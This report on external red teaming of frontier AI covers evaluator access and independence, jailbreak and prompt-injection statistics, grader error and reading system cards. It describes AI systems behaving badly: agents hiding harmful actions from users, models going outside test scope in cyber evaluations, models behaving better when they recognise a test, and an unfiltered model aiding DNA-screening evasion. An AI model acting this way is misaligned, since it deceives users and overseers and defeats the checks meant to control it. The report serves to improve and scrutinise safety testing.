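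The developer must give the team adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internals, its chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The team also needs relevant information, computing power, engineering support and time. The Code's 20 business days are only an example of adequate time, so a developer could defend a shorter period for repeating an established test, though a week for a new kind of test would be hard to justify.

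Appendix 3.5 adds independent external evaluators to the developer's own testing. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, and free from its control when they reach conclusions. They also need significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need to see.

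The developer may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. A developer that has seen the questions could train the model on them or adjust its filters to catch them, and the next model's score would mean very little. As a further precaution, SecureBio keeps some of its tasks within the organisation and gives developers only summary scores.

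A developer can skip external evaluation in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be one of the developer's own. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed the full risk assessment. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must see no materially different way for it to cause harm. Developers can therefore release minor updates without a full external test, but they make the comparison themselves.

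The other exemption applies when a developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A search could fail because so few evaluators are available or because the developer offered poor terms, so a regulator should ask to see the terms offered as well as the result.

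### Access after release

Measure 3.5 requires external access to continue once a model is on the market. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including both versions' chains of thought where available. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too. Evaluators can be given access through an online interface, on the developer's premises or hardware, or through downloadable weights. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing applicants, so university researchers can apply for access beyond the public product.

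The rules on data are looser after release than before. The developer may store and analyse the evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but may not train on their test inputs or outputs without permission. It may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to the Code's conditions. It also may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, unless the circumstances are exceptional, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for tests before release, so the contract determines when those findings can be published.

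### The evaluators' standard and the industry's account

Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave a lot to negotiation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, tried to set a floor in AEF-1, its standard for the minimum operating conditions of independent evaluations, which dates from December 2025. SecureBio, which helped write it, groups its requirements under five headings:

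- Access and resources: Adan and colleagues describe the minimum as open-ended querying of the model, and ideally access to its internals, with enough time and computing power for exploratory tests. Evaluators should also get information that bears on the question, such as system prompts, training details, known vulnerabilities and the developer's earlier results.
- Conflicts of interest: SecureBio discloses who funded each assessment, refuses any payment that depends on the result and lets no AI developer control its work.
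- Analytic autonomy: the evaluators decide the scope and methods, and how to present the results.
- Transparent methods and results: readers should learn enough to interpret a score. SecureBio reports the tests it ran, the tools and settings, the model version and the length of access.
- Sensitive information: evaluators may withhold dangerous details and protected intellectual property. SecureBio gives developers no authority to remove unfavourable findings, and states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

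A buyer could copy most of this into a contract. But SecureBio is describing its own compliance, and AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has sufficient access, and leaves open who can get that access and keep it from one model to the next.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes three functions of third-party assessment: checking the developer's own tests and reasoning (confirmation), testing the model with different methods (robustness), and lending the developer expertise or staff (supplementation). Only the second closely resembles external red teaming. The forum says effective assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", whereas AEF-1 starts from what is sufficient to support a conclusion. The forum also accepts employees as open-ended assessors if they are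 sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they test. Employees could not be independent external evaluators under the Code, because they depend on the developer for their pay.

Confirmation by outsiders can still be valuable when they lack the resources to repeat a test. Before releasing its downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI made them as dangerous as it could through fine-tuning, to estimate what a criminal might achieve. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed the final process in response, and published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. The forum concedes that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs.

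The network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), has issued its own guidance for third-party evaluators. It covers only automated evaluations, so teams of human attackers have less guidance to follow.

### Agreements with government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release.

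Both companies have since given both institutes unusually detailed material on safeguards, including several versions of their filters, filter scores, documented vulnerabilities and content policies. Charnock and colleagues count this as Level 2 access. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* (2026) calls the arrangements testing partnerships and says the institutes' work on capabilities and biological misuse led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's accounts do not give the terms for publication, length of access or resolving disagreements. The contract excerpts it published in 2025 come from agreements with other outside assessors, so the same terms may not apply to the institutes.

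The terms of access are also changing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing after models went beyond the intended boundaries in cyber evaluations by the UK institute and Irregular. The review covers how the parties agree on scope, when testers may connect a model to the internet or lower its safeguards, how they isolate and monitor it, when to stop a test, and whom to notify if something goes wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for giving evaluators access inside companies, lists access rights, the handling of information, independence and legal protection as subjects for agreements between the parties. Given the events of summer 2026, these agreements should also cover containment of the model.

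### Security, publication and money

Developers' main argument against wider access is security. Log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and notes on how to defeat a filter would be useful to criminals. An evaluator who works for several developers may carry one company's know-how to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and the risks manageable. Testers can examine a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site with temporary accounts and logging. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer can undermine evaluators' independence if it controls their notes and records.

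The incidents of summer 2026 weaken the claim that existing safeguards are enough, because most of them are designed to stop people from leaking or stealing information. In Irregular's tests, a configuration error gave models internet access they were not supposed to have. A developer therefore has good reason to examine a tester's containment before handing over a model with fewer safeguards. This supports higher standards of testing, including in the developer's own laboratories.

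OpenAI's contract excerpts require assessors to get written approval before they publish their work. They also treat the outputs of any model version that the public cannot use as confidential. Under this wording, results from a helpful-only version stay confidential even after the ordinary version is released, so the developer has the most control over the tests that best reveal a model's underlying capabilities. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published. Those reports show that publication is possible, but outsiders cannot tell what the company refused to approve or what testers decided not to submit.

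A fair contract could give the developer a fixed period, modeled on the Code's 30 business days, to request the removal of defined kinds of information. It could also let the tester disclose that something was removed. The developer could still correct errors and protect secrets, but could not suppress a bad result.

Financial conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result, but even a fixed fee can influence a tester who hopes for another contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this danger to the case of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Owning shares in an AI company or hoping to work at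 one can also influence testers.

Evaluators that refuse developers' money depend on donors, whose support is unpredictable and who may have ties to the industry. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, and The Decoder reported that the donors included employees of leading AI companies. SecureBio charges some companies for its costs and takes no money from others, and it discloses which arrangement it used.

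Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund instead. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to move to another developer after a set period, so that they and the developer didn't become too comfortable with each other. Rotation would take up specialists' time while they are scarce, because each new team would have to learn how a developer's systems work.

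The fund would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, the direct payment from developer to tester. It would be weaker if contributions were voluntary, because a company could stop paying after a damaging report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, which would make the non-profit's independence from its founders important from the start. Developers would still control access to their models, so an assessor with secure funding could lose access to the helpful-only version or the chain of thought before the next release. The fund would therefore need terms that prevent a developer from withdrawing access because it dislikes a finding.

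## Running the tests and measuring the results

Once the testers have a scope and access, they work in a loop. They define what counts as a successful attack, probe the system by hand, scale up with automated attacks, grade the outputs and check that the failures repeat. The developer fixes what they found, and the testers test again. Choices made during this process can change the reported success rate tenfold, even if the model stays the same.

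### Defining success in advance

Testers should write down what counts as success before they send the first prompt, because afterwards it is tempting to count whatever they found. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* also recommends approving the experiments, and even a draft of the results report, before getting the model. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's AI institute suggests starting from the decision the test will inform and asking which results would change the next step.

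The non-profit research group FAR.AI used a strict definition of a successful attack when it tested flagship models from four developers in mid-2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a response as a success only if it gave specific, usable guidance, kept to the attacker's original goal and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist for that request. A response that opened with an apology still counted if the instructions followed. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 requests in one domain, such as explosives or hacking. A 50% threshold could have produced more universal jailbreaks from the same outputs.

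For agents, the definition of a successful attack should cover both what the agent does and what it tells the user. In the prompt-injection contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI grader checked whether its final message hid this from the user. The 3% success rate therefore leaves out many attacks that worked but could have been noticed by an attentive user.

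The testers of the hypothetical assistant with 100 million users could count a prompt injection as successful if the assistant submits a form the user didn't ask for or sends stored personal data to another site. They should also specify what the attacker controls and knows, and how many attempts to allow. Contest participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Few real attackers would know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

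### Probing by hand

People are best at finding failures that nobody has defined yet. The AI Security Institute's experts probe models in two ways. In scenario-based probing, they ask for help with each step of a specific plan, such as committing a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start with a vague goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model will help them pursue it.

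But this takes a lot of time. The institute says its red teams usually test each scenario only once, so their findings show that a failure is possible but give little idea of how often it happens.

### Automated attacks

Automated testing lets red teams try large numbers of attacks, and the simplest kind recombines known techniques. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations, and tested 1,000 random combinations plus 500 assembled by one experienced red-teamer. To save money, they screened each jailbreak on eight requests per domain, retested those that passed on 24 new ones, and ran only the remaining few on all 72. A jailbreak had to work on half of the requests to pass each of the first two screens. One that works 75% of the time has only about a 3% chance of failing the first screen, so few good candidates are lost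 there.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's combinations produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, from half as many candidates. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The red-teamer mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more effectively. Both methods used the same building blocks, so the comparison couldn't show whether a person who wasn't limited to them would have found something new.

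More advanced automated attackers adapt to the target's responses. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that was trained to attack other models while they were trained to resist it. On a copy of the contest's scenarios, its attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and got it to sell an expensive item for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

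An automated attacker still needs a goal and a way to check whether it has succeeded. GPT-Red would not have detected that parents were getting no alerts about their children's conversations unless someone had made that a target. It can also produce thousands of variations on one flaw, which look like thousands of separate findings. OpenAI continues to use human and third-party testers alongside it.

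### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and about an 87% chance within 100. One tester could therefore report a model's attack success rate as 2% and another could report it as 87%, and both would be right. The rate means little unless the report also gives the number of attempts.

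Real attempts are not independent. An average success rate of 2% might mean that two out of 100 prompts always work and the rest never do. Someone who picks one of the 100 at random and sends it 100 times has a 2% chance of success, while someone who sends all 100 is certain to succeed. Attackers also learn from each other and reuse what works. In the prompt-injection contest, one participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

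The formula overestimates how many scenarios participants broke when they attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest. They made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, and 0.5% succeeded. If those attempts had been independent and evenly spread, at about 324 per scenario, participants should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some scenarios were probably much easier than others, and participants may have concentrated on those.

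Measuring success at several numbers of attempts is better than calculating it from a single rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports such measurements for attacks collected in an earlier contest. With one query, the attacks made models break their rules on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten queries this rose to nearly 100% for most models. The researchers selected attacks that had already worked on at least one model, so an attacker starting from nothing would take longer.

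### Grading the outputs

Testers can't read hundreds of thousands of outputs, so they usually have another language model grade them. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The grader catches 90 of the harmful ones (90%) but also wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones (2%). The testers report 288 harmful outputs, nearly three times the true number, and more than two-thirds of the flagged outputs are harmless.

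When harmful outputs are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the reported count. If the developer halves the number of harmful outputs from 100 to 50, the reported count falls only from 288 to 244, or about 15%.

The problem gets worse when testers generate many outputs per request and count the attack as successful if the grader flags any of them. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, the formula above gives an 87% chance of at least one flag among 100 harmless outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a case where the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false positives.

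Automated graders differ widely in how accurately they identify harmful outputs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four of them with human verdicts on 596 outputs. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful outputs but also flagged too many harmless ones. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. For every 100 outputs that were actually harmful, the classifier would report about 117 as harmful, and the worst chat model would report six or seven. Superficial additions that left the harmful text intact also changed the chat models' verdicts at least 57% of the time. A grader may also refuse to read harmful material, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used an uncensored model.

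Testers can correct the count if people grade a sample of the same outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, here 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes, here 98%. With a reported rate of 2.88%, the formula gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1%, which is the true rate.

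*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can mislead if testers measure the grader's accuracy on one model and apply it to another. Suppose a second model also produces 100 harmful outputs, but its writing style makes the grader wrongly flag 3% of the harmless ones. The grader reports 387, and the correction based on the first model turns this into 213. The second model then looks about twice as dangerous as the first, although both produced the same number of harmful outputs. Human graders should therefore check a sample from each model.

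FAR.AI published its grader's error rates, which lets readers check its conclusions. On 600 responses that its staff had graded by hand, the grader wrongly marked 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. So few false alarms could hardly create a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak must score 75% to count as universal. The misses matter more because, if they are spread evenly, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the published counts are probably too low. In biology, the grader missed about a third of successes, and even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67% on average. Finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence of safety than finding none in hacking, where the grader missed about 11%.

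### Reproducing, fixing and retesting

Before reporting a failure, testers should repeat the attack in fresh sessions and record how often it works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many no longer worked, although at least half still did on the Claude and GPT models. Outputs can vary even when testers set the model's randomness to zero, and two companies hosting the same model may run it differently. The International Network therefore advises keeping full logs of inputs, outputs and the grader's decisions, along with the model version, the hosting company and the settings.

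The developer can then retrain the model, add a filter or limit what an agent may do. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack that had worked on GPT-5.1 at rates of up to 95% or more now works less than 10% of the time, and only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but the model was trained against the same attacker, so testing it with a different one would give a better idea of how well it resists attacks it wasn't trained on.

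A retest should include the original attack, variations on it, and the rest of the test set, because a new version can be safer in one area and weaker in another. The red-teamer's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The retest should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test but be useless. OpenAI checked for this and reported that GPT-5.6's normal abilities had not suffered.

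### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts after the fix and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit. The same approximation gives the 6.5% for 46 clean conversations in the hypothetical scope.

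A low failure rate can still affect many people. If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day and fails in one out of 100,000, it fails 1,000 times a day. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Those attempts would also have to resemble real conversations, which red-team attempts don't, because red teams are trying to cause failures.

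The same arithmetic applies to FAR.AI's tests that found no universal jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks is universal, the true share could still be 0.3%. In a pool of more than 100 million combinations, that would be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks, if the sample was representative. The red-teamer also found none, which makes such a large number less likely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) expresses the result as a cost instead. It estimates that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. It adds that this is "not a certificate of safety", because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to their target.

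### Public competitions and time-limited bounties

Competitions bring in far more people than any company could hire. In an early example, the DEF CON exercise of August 2023, thousands of participants prompted chatbots. More recent events have had stricter rules and often target agents. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week-long challenge to get Claude to answer eight forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which supplied the attacks for *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, lasted a month. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with puzzles of increasing difficulty.

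| Event | Participants | Attempts | Results | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | Four teams shared $55,000; one used a universal jailbreak | Pass eight levels, one question each |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 successes, or 3.4% | 22 anonymous models; AI graders, with human experts for appeals |
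| HackerOne and Hack The Box, September 2025 | 217 active, of 504 registered | Not comparable | About 98% solved the first task and 34% the last | 11 tasks in ten days |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, results published 2026 | 464 | About 272,000 | 8,648 successes, or 3.2% | 13 anonymous models; the attack usually had to stay hidden from the user |

The two rates near 3% are hard to compare because the contests had different models, tasks and definitions of success. Each contest also has a second rate about four times as high. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, the average was 12.7% when the organisers counted by user session. In the prompt-injection contest, participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of their submissions succeeded. Anyone who quotes a success rate from a competition should state what it is a percentage of.

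A contest measures what motivated people can do in a limited time, so its results depend as much on the participants as on the model. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of the prompt-injection contest. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan, which ran both of the agent contests, started another in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.

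Bounties with a single hard target reveal less to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that would make the model answer five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering everything they found. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. If nobody claims such a prize, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards held or few people tried, unless the company publishes how many people took part and how many attempts they made.

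The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model is another useful measure, especially for models that every tester eventually breaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models, though the institute had still broken every system it tested. FAR.AI's clean results for two newer models don't contradict this, because its automated test excluded the adaptive methods that work best against strong safeguards.

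### Models that recognise tests

A test is supposed to predict how a model will behave with real users, but it fails to do so if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements in which a Claude model's internal activity suggested that it identified the input as a test in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

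Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The paper also cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering the model's internals. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave, which suggests that it had been behaving better because it recognised the test.

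Researchers disagree about how much it matters when a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and others in which the direction of the effect differed between models. Some models might behave better because they think someone is watching, while others might behave worse because they assume nobody can get hurt.

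The problem of models recognizing tests is probably most serious in tests of a model's own tendencies, such as whether it deceives its overseers. In a jailbreak test, a harmful answer is dangerous whether or not the model recognized the test. A refusal is more ambiguous, since the model might have complied with a more natural-looking request.

Testers can at least check how obvious their test is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how reliably models distinguish a given test's transcripts from real use. If models spot the test easily, testers should make it more realistic before relying on it. They should also report any remarks the model makes about being tested alongside the results. A model may recognize a test without saying so, but checking for this requires access to its internals, which few outside testers get.

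### Weak elicitation

A model can also look safe because the testers did not try hard enough. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, tested 27 models with one question at a time and no jailbreak, follow-up or second attempt after a refusal. It reports every figure as a lower bound. The results are useful for finding models that fail even this easy test, but a pass is almost no evidence that a model would resist a persistent attacker.

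Results also depend on the model's settings. Timm and colleagues ran models at high reasoning levels in their final tests, which generally makes jailbreaking harder. In the prompt-injection contest, most models had reasoning switched off. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a collection of successful attacks on one model, Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. Testers should use both the settings that customers get and the weakest ones an attacker can choose.

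The opposite mistake is to adjust the prompts until they do well on particular tasks and then report the score on those same tasks. This makes the model look more capable, or easier to attack, than it would on new tasks. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential errors in elicitation. It recommends using two to five items for exploration and splitting the rest, roughly 70–80% for adjusting the method and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the final set until they have finished adjusting the method.

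### Containing an agent during a test

A chatbot under attack produces text, but an agent can delete files, send emails or break into computers. The testers should therefore give the agent an isolated copy of the environment, with invented accounts and data, and no passwords that work anywhere else. They should disconnect this copy from the internet unless the test needs a connection. Disconnecting it also stops the agent from looking up the answers.

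Tests need technical barriers as well as instructions to keep models within scope. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test of July 2026, the prompt named several systems as out of scope, but the agents had live internet access. According to OpenAI, the institute found 19 events in which models went outside that scope.

Before a contest, Gray Swan and third parties it enlists attack its simulated environments to check whether an agent could escape. Gray Swan then monitors the agents for signs of a breakout. A person must be in charge of each agent, and the company bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving one. The public can attack only models with their safeguards on. Vetted participants who have signed non-disclosure agreements can sometimes attack models without safeguards in private contests. A company commissioning its own test could adopt the same rules, and should also name someone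 with the authority to stop the test at any hour.

Containing a test tends to make it less realistic. Live internet access brought the UK institute's test closer to what a human attacker would face, while a model may more easily recognise a sealed environment of invented companies as a test. One compromise is to do most of the work in a simulation, then try only a few of the successful attacks on the real system, with its owner's consent and limits on the possible damage. GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine before it attacked the real one, where the damage was limited to some very cheap merchandise.

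## Judging how rigorous a developer's red teaming is

Most people who have to judge a red-team test only read about it in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. The developer decides what goes into the card, so readers need a way to tell whether a test was demanding or just well described.

Feffer and Sinha asked in 2024 whether red teaming was "security theater" and found that companies' exercises differed in purpose, target, participants, resources, and what happened to the findings. Disclosure was still erratic in April 2025, when Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to customers without publishing a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British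 institute.

Google has since published much more. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered weapons, hacking, manipulation and the automation of AI research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for the first three, and another on how Google rates the severity of jailbreaks. The complaint that outsiders learn almost nothing is therefore out of date for the largest American developers. It is still hard to tell how good the tests are, and a report's length is a poor guide to their quality.

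### Ten questions to ask about a test

The table applies ten questions to SecureBio's recent test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risks, done before the model's release on 17 November 2026. The answers come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), except the one on payment, which gives SecureBio's general policy.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer for this test |
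|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | Skill and independence vary | SecureBio, including its own virologists |
| Who paid them? | A tester may hope for another contract | SecureBio's policy is to disclose the funding of each assessment |
| Which version of the model? | Safeguards can change the result completely | One underlying model with several sets of safeguards |
| What access did they have? | It limits which failures they can see | Versions with the biological filters off, and one with no biological safeguards |
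| How long did they have? | Short tests miss things | 26 October to 13 November, or 15 weekdays |
| How much effort did they make? | Weak attempts make a model look safe | At least ten runs of a virology test, plus questioning by hand |
| What counted as success? | A loose definition can change the rate | For safeguards, the model refusing a dangerous request |
| What are the results, and out of how many? | A percentage alone hides the sample size | 2.1% of requests refused on one test, later 100% |
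| Did anyone retest the fixes? | A fix may not work | Yes, on the same test |
| Could the testers publish? | Otherwise the developer controls the story | Yes, 15 days after release |

The most important details were which versions SecureBio tested and what OpenAI fixed. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the screening that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With full production safeguards, the model refused every time. With the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, while previous OpenAI models had refused them all. The filters had masked a weakness in the model's own training. SecureBio reported this four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without filters.

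A reader who saw only the final product's score would not have known about this weakness. It matters because an attacker may find a jailbreak that defeats the filters, and because some trusted customers can have the filters switched off.

A percentage is also stronger evidence when it is based on more requests. A refusal rate of 2.1% could mean one refusal in 48 requests or 21 in 1,000. If the updated model refused all 48 requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule for clean results in the previous section. If it refused all 1,000, the rate could be no higher than about 0.3%.

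SecureBio received the updated versions on 6 November, only a week before its final report and 11 days before release. The whole test took less than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example, though SecureBio had the advantage of reusing established tests.

### Reading the latest system cards

The version question is trickiest for Anthropic's cards, because the company sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is more permissive and approved organisations can apply to use it. The two can perform very differently. In its June 2026 card for the previous generation, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was far better than another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, at tasks such as developing exploits for software weaknesses.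 Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its filters detected hacking requests and passed them to that model.

Someone deciding whether to offer Fable to employees needs the results of tests with safeguards, while someone worried about what a thief could do with the stolen model needs the results without them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should always report both, and found that most reported only one. In their case study, GPT-4o had dangerous capabilities and also complied with many harmful requests. That combination is more worrying than either finding alone, because a model is safer if it reliably refuses harmful requests or knows too little to help much with them.

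Another sign of rigor is a threshold that the developer set before the test. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 describes a biology exercise in which experts worked on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's next threshold for biological risk.

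Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the card, agreed with that decision but complained that readers could not tell what score would have crossed the threshold. This is a serious gap, because a developer that can decide what score counts after seeing the results can always conclude that the model fell short.

Anthropic gives the number of participants, so readers can see how small the exercise was. If 13 out of 16 people agree with a statement, the share who agree in a larger group of similar people could be anywhere from about 54% to 96%. The responses are also opinions about what participants could have done alone. Giving experts the same task without the model would test those opinions directly.

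Very low rates also need careful reading. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful chat requests, and 0.01 or 0.02 when the user adds a jailbreak, depending on the configuration. A rate that rounds to 0.00 could still be almost 0.5%, or one request in 200. The agent results are much worse, with a 30% violation rate on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, and a 33% success rate for prompt injections on the AgentDojo benchmark. A company building an agent should start with these results, not the chat figures. The 33% isn't comparable with the 3% from the public prompt-injection contest, because the two tests used different attacks and scenarios.

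A low rate of unwanted actions in real use can still mean many such actions if a model is heavily used. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, or fewer than 100 per million.

A retest's results no longer apply once the model changes. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked the new model against jailbreaks from earlier testing. Ten weeks later, it reported in the card for GPT-6.2 that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse again. In response, OpenAI had adjusted what the models refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI for reporting this plainly but considered the problem only partly mitigated.

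A buyer should therefore match the system card to the exact version on offer. The card's date also matters, because developers revise their cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, which makes revisions easier to check.

### Comparing eight companies

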